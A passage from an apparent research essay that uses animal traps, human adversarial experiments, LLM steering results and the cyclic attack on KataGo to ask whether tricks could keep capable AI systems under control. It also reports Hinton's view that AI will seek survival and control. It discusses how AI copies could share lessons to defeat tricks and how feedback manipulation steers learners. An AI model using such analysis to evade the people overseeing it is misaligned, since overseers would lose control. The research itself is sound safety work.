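| Sydney bandicoots | Lived with dingoes | About 4,000 years | Avoided gardens with dogs |

These figures reflect when researchers looked, which may be long after the change happened. The wallabies could have lost their habit in 30 years instead of 130, and the bandicoots' ancestors may have learned to avoid dingoes within a few generations of meeting them.

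Joel Berger and colleagues published the moose result in 2001. When the predators first returned, they killed moose more easily because the moose had stopped reacting to predators' sounds and smells. Carthey and Blumstein suggest that in such cases prey still have the ability to recognise an old predator and need only some experience to reactivate it. The bettongs had no such history with cats, but they still became warier within 18 months and larger and faster within four years. Nobody has tested whether prey generally relearn an old predator faster than they learn a new one.

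Fast learning helps only the animals that survive long enough to learn. Martin compared wild crayfish with crayfish from farms that keep fish out. Both came from a species that evolved alongside largemouth bass. When water from a bass tank entered their aquarium, the wild crayfish spent about 80% of the time hiding, while the farmed ones did not change their behaviour. Martin then tethered 25 of each kind at the edges of five lakes for a day. About 45% of the wild crayfish survived, compared with 15% of the farmed ones. If those rates held for three days, 9% of the wild crayfish would be left and only 0.3% of the farmed ones. The farmed crayfish may have been worse off for other reasons, such as diet, and the tethers kept both kinds from fleeing far.

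These findings suggest that surprise would give someone hoping to control an AI system a limited advantage. Surprise helps most at the first encounter, and less if the target has already met something similar. If the target survives and can learn, the advantage can fade within months. That is another reason to save the best trick for the decisive moment, as the goat hunters did.

The quoll and wallaby findings also suggest that an old trick could work again. Once a threat has gone, prey tend to lose defences that are a burden to maintain. Similarly, developers who stop training new models against an attack that nobody uses any more may save some effort but leave those models open to it.

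## Comparative studies of how flexible animals escape traps

If a trick stops working once its target has learned about it, animals that learn easily should be the hardest to keep fooling. An ideal test would rank many species by flexibility, set the same trap for all of them and see which escaped. Most of the evidence instead comes from a few clever species facing different threats, and researchers probably studied some of them because they had coped so well with those threats.

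### Sperm whales and open-boat whalers

The best data come from nineteenth-century whaling. American crews searched from sailing ships and, on sighting sperm whales, rowed out in small boats and threw harpoons by hand. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021) analysed logbooks covering 77,749 days of searching in the North Pacific in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*. Crews sighted sperm whales on 2,405 of those days. For each sighting, the researchers calculated how many years had passed since the first recorded sighting within 1,000 kilometres.

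In the first few years of whaling in a region, the number of whales that crews harpooned per day with a sighting fell by about 58%, then levelled off.

The first crews to reach the North Pacific don't seem to have been more skilled than later ones. When they hunted in other oceans, they processed 0.80 whales per sighting day, about the same as the 0.77 for crews that arrived later. Another possible explanation is that crews killed the easiest whales first, just as a trap seems to weaken when mostly trap-shy animals are left. But this matches the logbooks only if the whale population was a strange one, in which crews harpooned 2.2% of the whales every time they sighted them and the rest only 1.6% of the time.

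The remaining explanation is learning. Female sperm whales live with their young in family units of about ten, and two units often travel together for a week or two. If each unit learned only from its own encounters, too few would have met whalers in the early years to explain such a fast drop. The best-fitting model assumes that a unit with no experience of whalers acts like an experienced one while the two travel together. It explains 40% of the variation in the strike rate, compared with 28% for both the model in which each unit learns alone and the model with easy whales. On AIC, a standard score for comparing models, it has about 10 times as much support as the model in which each unit learns alone and about 29 times as much as the one with easy whales.

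However, nobody watched one unit copy another. Whitehead and colleagues inferred the copying from the shape of a curve, and they accept that a mixture of the other explanations might also produce a steep fall. Fleeing early may also have made whales easier to see, which would add sightings of whales the crews couldn't catch.

To escape whalers, sperm whales may mostly have needed to drop an old habit. When killer whales attack, sperm whales gather in a slow group at the surface and fight back with their jaws and tails, which often works. This defence helped whalers, who hunted from rowing boats and could only reach whales at the surface. Whalers wrote that the whales began to warn each other, flee upwind and attack the boats. In the best-fitting model, the number of whales harpooned per sighting day fell from about 0.96 to about 0.41, so learning made the whalers' method much less reliable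 but didn't stop it from working.

### Chimpanzees and snares

Wire snares that African hunters set for small game also catch chimpanzees by the hand or foot. At Bossou in Guinea, such injuries are rare even though the chimpanzees live beside a village and snare hunting is common. Ohashi and Matsuzawa (2011), in *Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees*, describe six attempts by Bossou chimpanzees to break or disable a snare, two of which succeeded. Five males, from juveniles to adults, made these attempts. Ohashi and Matsuzawa suggest that the behaviour has passed down through the group and helps keep injuries rare.

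Two successes are very little evidence for that, especially since people were protecting the same chimpanzees. Ohashi and Matsuzawa's team removed snares from the forest. *A Wild Chimpanzee Uses a Stick to Disable a Snare at Bossou* (Sugiyama and Humle, 2011) reports that snares were officially banned in the chimpanzees' core area after a young female was maimed in 1989, although some villagers kept setting them.

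Despite its title, Sugiyama and Humle's paper describes a failed attempt to disarm a snare. In 2005 the group's top-ranking male noticed a young tree that someone had bent to power the snare. He gave an alarm call, and the five females and juveniles with him froze. He then poked at the leaves with a 30-centimetre stick, which was too short to reach the hidden wire, and gave up after a local guide came closer. The snare stayed intact, but the whole party left unhurt, perhaps more because of his warning than his attempt to disarm it.

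Chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park have fared worse. *Snare Removal Program in Kibale National Park* (Wrangham and Mugume, 2000) reports that members of one community sometimes recognise a hidden snare and walk around it, but at other times fail to see it, perhaps because play or other chimpanzees distract them. The yearly risk of being snared was 3.7%. Of 59 chimpanzees at least six years old, four had lost a hand and another 12 had other noticeable wounds. *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge* reports that 26 of 72 known chimpanzees in another Kibale community had scars or deformities from snares.

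At the Kibale rate, a community of Bossou's size (12 to 23 members) would have an injury every one to two years. That would mean many injuries over several decades, so Bossou's small population doesn't fully explain why they are rare there. But nobody knows how many snares each group encountered, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the chimpanzees' own skill contributed.

Removing snares seems to work better than relying on chimpanzees to avoid them. At Ngogo, also in Kibale, *ASU primatology, snare removal program supports chimpanzee conservation* (ASU News, 2024) reports 12 snared chimpanzees before people began removing snares in 2011 and one afterwards. Poachers also adapt, so an animal's flexibility doesn't guarantee that it will avoid traps. When patrols began removing snares at Kibale, poachers set them in thicker vegetation and jumped off the trail to hide where they had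 turned.

### Cockatoos, household bins and brain size

Sydney's sulphur-crested cockatoos, large white parrots, have learned to flip open household bins and eat the scraps. The habit spread from three suburbs to 44 as birds copied each other. Residents responded by protecting their bins. In *Is bin-opening in cockatoos leading to an innovation arms race with humans?*, Klump, Major and colleagues (2022) studied how these defences spread. Science News reports that the team inspected more than 3,000 bins in four suburbs and surveyed residents online.

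Residents who changed how they protected their bins most often said they did so because cockatoos had beaten the old method, according to Scientific American's *Cockatoos Work to Outsmart Humans in Escalating Garbage Bin Wars*. One video shows a bird nudging a brick off a lid before opening the bin. Rubber snakes, which work only if the bird mistakes them for real snakes, didn't work very well either. The researchers saw no birds get into bins with stronger protection, such as weights hung from the lid.

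The clearest attempt to trick the birds did poorly, while physical barriers did better. This supports the claim that flexible animals are hard to fool, but also suggests that people can still stop an animal they can't fool. In AI, the equivalent of a lock on the bin would be limits on what a system can reach, which don't depend on fooling it.

The evidence that the birds are learning to beat the defences is thin, though. It rests largely on residents' reports, and Lucy Aplin, the study's senior author, calls the evidence for an arms race indirect. *An arms race over food waste*, an article by members of the team in The Conversation, says they have yet to assess the different defences in detail. Their suspicion that rubber snakes don't work rests partly on how few people use them, which is weak evidence. A cockatoo that leaves a protected bin alone may be able to open it but prefer an easier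 one next door.

Clever animals don't invent a solution everywhere they could use it. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* describes cockatoos in western Sydney that have learned to operate twist-handle drinking fountains, succeeding in 41% of attempts. Such fountains are common, but the researchers know of no other place where cockatoos do this.

In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues analyzed records of more than 600 introductions of birds to new places by people and reported that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They reported a similar pattern in mammals in 2008. These studies come closer to a test across species than the stories of whales, chimpanzees and cockatoos do. *Rethinking raptors* gives one possible reason for the pattern, noting that researchers have linked innovation in parrots and the crow family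 to larger relative brain size.

However, people don't randomly choose which species to introduce, and large-brained species differ from others in many ways besides intelligence. Coping with a new environment also doesn't show that an animal could resist a deliberate opponent.

### Where learning breaks down

Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, argue that learning ability alone can be a poor predictor of which animals adjust to a trap. They point out that even people can't resist sugar and fat. To learn to escape, an animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience an outcome and adjust its behaviour, and a clever animal can fail at any of these steps.

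Some animals never perceive the cue. Muddy water stops fathead minnows from seeing new predators well enough to learn about them, and camouflage hides a snare from an approaching chimpanzee. Others can perceive the cue but ignore it because of their history. Some birds start breeding according to day length and ignore warm winters, because winter warmth did not help their ancestors predict the coming spring.

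Ignoring a cue can be the best policy for a long time. Suppose one action is right 90% of the time, and a cue points to the right action only 80% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an animal does better by always taking that action than by following the cue. But if the cue later becomes perfectly reliable, an animal that has stopped paying attention to it will not notice the change.

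An animal's response can also prevent it from learning. If it always runs from tourists, it never discovers that they are harmless. Loud noises such as gunshots can trigger a fixed startle reaction that grows stronger with repetition. Both reactions can keep an animal away from a place for a long time, but they give no control over what it does elsewhere.

The animal also has to experience an outcome it can learn from. It can't learn if its first mistake kills it. A train, for example, can arrive so soon after the first warning that an animal has no time to react. The outcome can also come too late or where the animal can't see it. Frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so a female may never find out that it dried up and killed her tadpoles. She may be able to learn and still choose the same sort of pond next year.

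Finally, some animals experience the bad outcome but don't adjust, because they have seen such outcomes before. If an option has always failed 70% of the time, three failures in a row will happen by chance about a third of the time, so they are weak evidence that anything has changed. If it used to fail only 10% of the time, the chance of three in a row would be one in a thousand. Psychologists call this slowness to give up on an unreliable reward the partial reinforcement effect. Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues suggest that it may keep plant-eating mammals coming back to a harmful new plant, because they are used to food that varies in toxicity.

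### When learning sets the trap

Some animals are trapped only because they learned. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats because the scraps are an easy meal. But the scraps are poor food and don't suit their chicks, so a bird that was slower to connect boats with food would be safer. To escape, a gannet that follows boats would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time.

Red-necked grebes, a kind of diving bird, show how a sensible learning rule can go wrong. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy* (Kloskowski, 2021) covers grebes on fish ponds in eastern Poland between 1996 and 2014. Fisheries stock some ponds with tiny young carp, which grow into good food by the time the grebe chicks hatch. They stock others with year-old carp. A few of these are small enough for adult grebes to eat in spring, but they soon grow too big for chicks to swallow, and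 they also reduce the supply of insects. Many broods on these ponds fail. The fisheries switch ponds between the two kinds of stocking at irregular intervals.

The grebes learned from experience. After breeding on a poor pond, they moved the next year in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 12 of 53 after breeding on a good one. In 25 of the 33 moves from poor ponds, they chose a pond that had been good the year before. Yet 26 of the 33 moves ended on a pond that was poor in the new year. Good and poor ponds were about equally common, so a grebe choosing at random would have picked a poor one only about half the time. Of the 40 poor ponds, 21 became good the following year, so the birds would probably have done better by staying.

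The sample is small, and Kloskowski couldn't follow birds that left the study area. The rule is still reasonable, because natural ponds change more slowly, and even among the fish ponds, 46 of the 53 good ones where grebes had nested were still good a year later. It failed where the fisheries changed the stock faster than the birds expected.

No one was trying to trap the grebes, but anyone who knew their rule could have trapped them by making each pond good one year and poor the next. The birds would have perceived every pond accurately and still ended up in the wrong place. Likewise, someone who knows how an AI system learns from feedback might be able to steer it by controlling which actions appear to succeed. Learning better would not protect a system against this, and might make it respond to the manipulation sooner.

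### When flexibility helps

Flexibility is most useful for escaping a trap when an animal can survive its early mistakes. The best evidence comes from Australian marsupials that try to eat poisonous cane toads. Planigales, which are tiny hunters, can survive a small dose of the toxin and learn to leave toads alone. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, explain that northern quolls can also learn but tend to attack large toads, and the first one kills them.

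Researchers gave quolls small dead toads coated with a chemical that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls avoided live toads and survived. The training gave them a first mistake they could survive, without making them any cleverer. AI developers do the same for their own system when they attack it in a test environment before releasing it.

The animal also needs prompt feedback that it can connect with what it did. Conservationists can sometimes supply this. Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues mention a system that warns bears before a train arrives, so that they can learn to get off the track in time. Pest controllers do the reverse, using slow-acting poisons that delay illness so that rats don't develop bait shyness.

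Sharing lets one animal's experience protect others. In Whitehead and colleagues' model, the chance that a family unit had met whalers after *T* years is

1 − e^(−0.114*T*)

After three years, the chance that a single unit knows about whalers is about 29%. If two units travel together and the inexperienced one follows the other's lead, the chance that at least one of them knows rises to about 51%. If ten units shared what they knew, it would be about 97%.

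Copies of an AI system can share what they learn far more widely than whales can, and they may learn even from a trick that destroys one of them, as long as a record of what happened survives. The same three conditions suggest that a trick would last against a capable system only if it worked the first time, hid its effects long enough that nobody connected them with the cause, or kept the target from warning other copies.

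## Experiments on humans, the most general animal

People learn faster than whales or cockatoos, and they can use language to warn each other about a trap. Researchers can also test a trick on hundreds of people and ask what they noticed. Humans are therefore the best animal for finding out whether a general mind still has responses that an outsider can exploit.

### Whether a large brain frees people from traps

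In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the evolutionary psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues that people are drawn to exaggerated stimuli much as Tinbergen's birds were. Animals mostly encounter such stimuli when experimenters build them, but people make their own, such as sugary drinks, huge-eyed stuffed animals and speeches about menacing enemies. Barrett thinks that when people recognise these stimuli, their "giant brain" lets them control themselves and override an instinct.

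That claim is about what people can do, not how often they do it. Barrett also blames supernormal stimuli for obesity and for the extraordinary violence of the last century's wars, which suggests that people often fail to do it.

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, suspect that whole societies are stuck in evolutionary traps of their own making. They use the term for a practice that began as useful, has become hard to give up, and harms human well-being around the world or may later do so. Their main example is antibiotic resistance. Antibiotics save lives but also favour resistant bacteria, so doctors need new drugs, and bacteria then evolve resistance to those.

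They list 14 of these traps, including overconsumption, misinformation and nuclear weapons. They judge that 12 may already have reached the stage where escape becomes difficult, and that ten are growing. These figures are expert opinion. Ten of the researchers proposed the traps, three of them did most of the assessment, and the team calls the result a first step.

Many of these cases wouldn't meet field biologists' standard, because they can arise without anyone preferring the bad option. A government may wish that nuclear weapons didn't exist but keep its own because its rivals have them. So Barrett and Søgaard Jørgensen's team could both be right, since one person can put down a sugary drink while millions who understand a shared problem stay stuck because nobody gains by acting first. To exploit that kind of weakness in a group of AI systems, an outsider would have to change their incentives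 rather than fake a cue.

### Pictures made to fool machines

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial images, which had seemed to fool only machines, on people. Nobody can calculate which changes to an image would most mislead a brain, so the researchers looked for changes that fooled ten image classifiers at once. They first gave the classifiers an added layer that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. They changed pixels by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still named the right object.

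In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on pictures with the same changes added upside down, so visual clutter alone doesn't explain the errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

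Sometimes neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the answer the researchers were aiming for more than half the time, so the alterations did steer them, though weakly.

The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Everyone saw the pictures for the same short time, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may have answered faster because a change had convinced them. The slow answers may therefore have come from the pictures that worked less well, so the difference doesn't show that thinking longer protected people.

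Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture, such as a vase of flowers, one altered so that a network would call it a cat and the other so that it would call it a truck. In some rounds they asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the less distorted picture. Elsayed and Mozer write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants usually felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet their choices matched the network's labels more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

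The effect was tiny at that level. People chose the answer the change favored on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. The hidden signal seems to determine people's answers only when they have almost no other information.

A 52% chance of getting the choice an attacker wants is almost useless for controlling one person, but it could matter across a population. If 10,000 people each made one independent choice with a 52% chance of favoring the attacker, the attacker would almost certainly get a majority.

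Researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that the agreement falls to near chance when experimenters control for which images and answer options they use. The paired pictures avoid part of this problem because both versions show the same object and people answer the same question about each.

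### Stronger changes, and whether they still fool anyone

Changes to a picture affect people much more when they are designed on a network that has gone through adversarial training, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had little effect.

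This is likely because adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns. To fool such a network, an attacker has to change features that people use too.

These changes were small compared with the usual difference between two photographs, but they weren't invisible. Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each of the picture's 150,528 numbers, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Their limit was 30. Spread evenly, that allows each number to change by

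30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

If the numbers run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is about 20 steps out of 255, or ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

Gaziv's pictures may therefore not have fooled people at all. If someone paints a beak and feathers onto a photograph of a dog until it looks like a bird, a viewer who says "bird" has described the picture fairly well. The evidence that Elsayed and colleagues fooled people is stronger, because viewers with enough time still named the original object.

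Gaziv and colleagues also found that the effect was about the same whether people looked for 100 or 800 milliseconds. This counts against the idea that any extra time helps, although 800 milliseconds leaves little time to reflect.

All these attackers managed without access to anyone's brain, by searching on artificial networks and hoping that the result would carry over.

### An opponent that controls the rewards

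Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to steer people's choices over a whole game. They first trained a neural network to imitate how people had played that game. A second program, the adversary, was then trained against the imitation until it was good at pushing the imitation's choices in a particular direction. Finally, the adversary played against new volunteers.

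In the simplest game, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times, seeing a smiling face when they got a reward and a sad face when they didn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer a side that the researchers had picked in advance, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply reward one side more. The 157 participants chose the target side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

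The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It first rewarded people for choosing the target side. Once they had settled there, it assigned rewards to the other side, where people would probably miss them.

Suppose a woman chooses the other side on 30% of her turns. If that side's 25 rewards came at random, she would collect seven or eight of them. If the adversary saves them for turns when she has only a 10% chance of choosing that side, she will collect two or three. She will then reasonably conclude from what she has seen that the other side rarely gives rewards. The adversary did the same thing to people that the fisheries did to the Polish grebes, except that it did so on purpose.

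In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of the 350 turns. The adversary had less power than in the first game, because it could change only the order of the shapes and had no access to people's responses. People made 11.7 mistakes on average with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

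The third game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that chose its repayments at random. A second adversary, trained to make both players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can also steer people towards a fairer result.

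CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as calling the implications "potentially quite staggering". The games justify only part of that, because the adversary had more control than most advertisers or confidence tricksters have. It had limited rewards to give, but it decided when they appeared, and the players had no other way to learn which choice would be rewarded.

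More worryingly, the researchers needed little prior information to build the adversary. For the first game, they built their imitation from the ordinary choices of 484 people, none of whom had faced an adversary. Someone with enough records of an AI system's behavior could try the same thing without seeing inside it, but the records would have to come from the system they were targeting. In simulations, the adversary built for people got a simple learning program to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the adversary built for that program got the imitation of people to choose it 58% of the time.

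*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first game with language models. The models chose between two planets that were equally likely to have gold, and the researchers trained a separate adversary for each model.

| Player | Target choices without the adversary | Target choices with the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, in Dezfouli and colleagues' game | 50% (assumed) | 70% |
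| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The three more capable models chose the target more often than GPT-3.5 did. They tended to find gold on one planet and stay there, while people kept trying both. When the planets paid equally, this habit lost them little gold, and Gemini-1.5 earned about as much as people did. Against an opponent, it made the models predictable. This is a small piece of evidence that a more capable system can be easier to steer. But all four models are now old, and they were told to answer with one letter, which left them little room to work out that somebody was rigging the game.

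### What time and warning change

Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test whether people would resist the adversary if they knew about it. Other experiments suggest a warning would help somewhat. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* describes a similar game of repeated choices in which some feedback was more credible than the rest. People learned more from the credible feedback, but their learning was still biased.

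Warnings can also do harm. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which some people knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions. They trusted and cooperated less, and everyone ended up worse off. People who weren't sure whether an AI was involved behaved normally. The loss of trust resembles the overreaction of prey that hide for too long, and an opponent could exploit it by making people suspicious of a partner they should trust.

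People still have biases that a patient opponent can exploit. This usually works less well when they have time to look again, other information to check and a reason to be suspicious. The evidence is better for time than for warnings, since people with unlimited time nearly always named the object in an altered picture. But time didn't remove the bias completely. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in altered pictures, people got 13.5% wrong, compared with 8.9% when the changes were upside down. Some of that difference may be because the changes hid useful parts of the picture.

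Outside a laboratory, people can also protect themselves by asking a friend or by no longer playing. A general AI system may have similar options, and some developers hope that extra thinking time will protect their systems too.

### Cats and babies

Less capable creatures can influence people for years without deceiving them about much. For *The cry embedded within the purr*, McComb, Taylor and colleagues recorded cats purring when they wanted food and at other times. According to Why Evolution Is True's *A cat’s “solicitation purr” contains a cry* (2015), they used ten cats and played the recordings at equal volume to 50 people. Even listeners who had never owned a cat found the food purrs more urgent and less pleasant, and cat owners reacted more strongly.

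The food purr contains a higher sound of 220 to 520 hertz, similar in pitch to a baby's cry. When the researchers removed only this sound, listeners found the purr less urgent. McComb and colleagues suggest that the purr exploits a sensitivity that helps mammals care for their young. But they asked people to rate recordings and didn't measure whether the cats got fed sooner.

McComb told HealthDay (2009) that cats learn to exaggerate the cry because their owners respond to it, and that cats have years to train their owners. A cat can practise on its owner every morning. It also has little need for secrecy, because its owner knows it wants food and usually doesn't mind.

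Babies influence adults even more strongly. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks prompt adults to care for an infant. Toy makers exaggerate these features, which is why Barrett counts huge-eyed stuffed animals as supernormal stimuli. A baby's cry is harder to ignore than its face, because an adult can hear it from another room.

### Hinton's mother and baby

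The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, thinks people should build on this kind of influence. In August, Fortune (2025) reported a talk in which he argued that any smart AI system will soon develop two further goals, staying alive and gaining more control. He doesn't expect people to keep such systems in check by dominating them. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, because a baby controlling its mother is the only model he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

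Hinton explained further in an interview with Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* reports that he has admitted the technical details are unclear.

Making an AI system care about people is very different from luring or confusing it. A trick works because the target gets something wrong, so it tends to fail once the target understands it. A mother can know exactly why crying affects her and still feed the baby, because she wants the baby to live, and being clever makes her better at looking after it. If an AI system really cared about people, greater generality wouldn't weaken this protection the way it might weaken a trick.

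Hinton is probably wrong that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Cuckoo chicks steer adult warblers, and cats have some influence over their owners. But both seem to exploit parental care, so they support his broader point that care can give the weaker party influence over the stronger one.

The cuckoo also shows how such a system could go wrong. The warblers respond to signs of a hungry brood, and the cuckoo fakes those signs. An AI system that had learned to care about signs of human need might obey a criminal who imitated them. It might also come to prefer exaggerated signs of human happiness to people who were actually well.

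Other critics object to the relationship itself. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's idea "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, TMTPost reports. Her objection is serious if people want control and not just safety. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it can't choose where the family lives or overrule her when she takes it to the doctor. People in that position might be safe but have very little say over their future.

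Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He described the proposal as a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder. LeCun wants AI systems that can act only to achieve set goals within strict limits, including empathy and subservience to humans. That would give people more authority than a baby has, but developers would still have to make the limits hold in situations they hadn't foreseen.

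Marie Boran, writing for TechCentral.ie in 2026, called the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Her criticism applies more to Hinton's choice of image than to whether care would work, since fathers and adoptive parents also respond to a crying child.

The biggest practical limit is that developers would have to build the care in before they needed it. People might discover a trick that stops an already hostile AI system, but crying would have no effect on a system that had never learned to care.

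## Experiments on superhuman Go programs

A Go program can play only one board game, whereas people can learn to do almost anything. But the best programs play Go far better than any person. If skill alone protected a system from tricks, these programs should be among the hardest systems to fool.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

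### How KataGo learns and how its attacker trained

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learned by self-play, playing tens of millions of games against itself. Given a position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches by trying out moves and replies and using the network to rate the resulting positions. Each step of this search is called a "visit". Self-play trains the network to suggest the moves that the search favored and to predict which side won.

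Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it searches with more than 128 visits per move. They trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses. They could give the copy any position and read its output, but the attack did not use the network's internal parameters. The attacker's network had about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million, and started with random values.

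The attacker played only against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used the frozen copy to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program models its opponent as a copy of itself. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

The attacker's first trick was to get KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. When KataGo passed, its network predicted a win by 134 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They ran the training again with the rule in place, which produced a much better trick.

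Strange play alone was far less effective than a directed search for weaknesses, as with adversarial images. Without search, an older version of KataGo lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random, but searching with as few as four visits per move made it much harder to beat.

### A ring around a ring

Imagine an army that besieges a small fort by forming a closed circle around it. A second army arrives and surrounds the besiegers. They could still save themselves by taking the fort, but they ignore the danger until it is too late.

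In the cyclic attack, the attacker sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker captures the ring, and KataGo loses too many stones to recover.

For most of such a game, KataGo gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning. Often this estimate collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues' results show how little extra search helped:

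| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be between about 58% and 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a program that no person could beat by playing well.

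Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker played about 1 million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo.

### Why a beginner can beat the program that beats KataGo

The attacker plays Go very badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. The team also put it on a public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats any novice. This kind of relation is called *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors.

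Ordinary ratings can't describe it. The Elo system gives each player one number, R, and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The attacker's rating would have to be about 600 points above KataGo's to produce a 97% win rate. Its results against people imply a rating far below KataGo's, so no single rating fits both sets of results.

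A rating therefore measures how well a program does against the usual range of opponents. It is weak evidence of worst-case reliability, which is how the program does against the opponent that suits it least. If the dangerous rings came up in one normal game in 100,000, KataGo could misjudge every one and still have a nearly perfect record. An attacker, however, can try to create one in every game. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

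*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes a useful test of worst-case reliability. A program fails if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. KataGo fails this test badly, since almost any amateur would know to capture the small group inside the ring. One online discussion goes further in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The dispute is partly about what "superhuman" means, since KataGo is superhuman against anyone who tries to beat it by playing good Go.

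### How the trick spread to other programs

Wang and colleagues also tried their attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and did much better with the same idea, playing without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each using 100,000 visits.

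*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as other programs that lose to cyclic attacks. Golaxy and FineArt are closed products whose networks outsiders can't download, so a trick developed on an open program can also work against a closed one.

### Three defences

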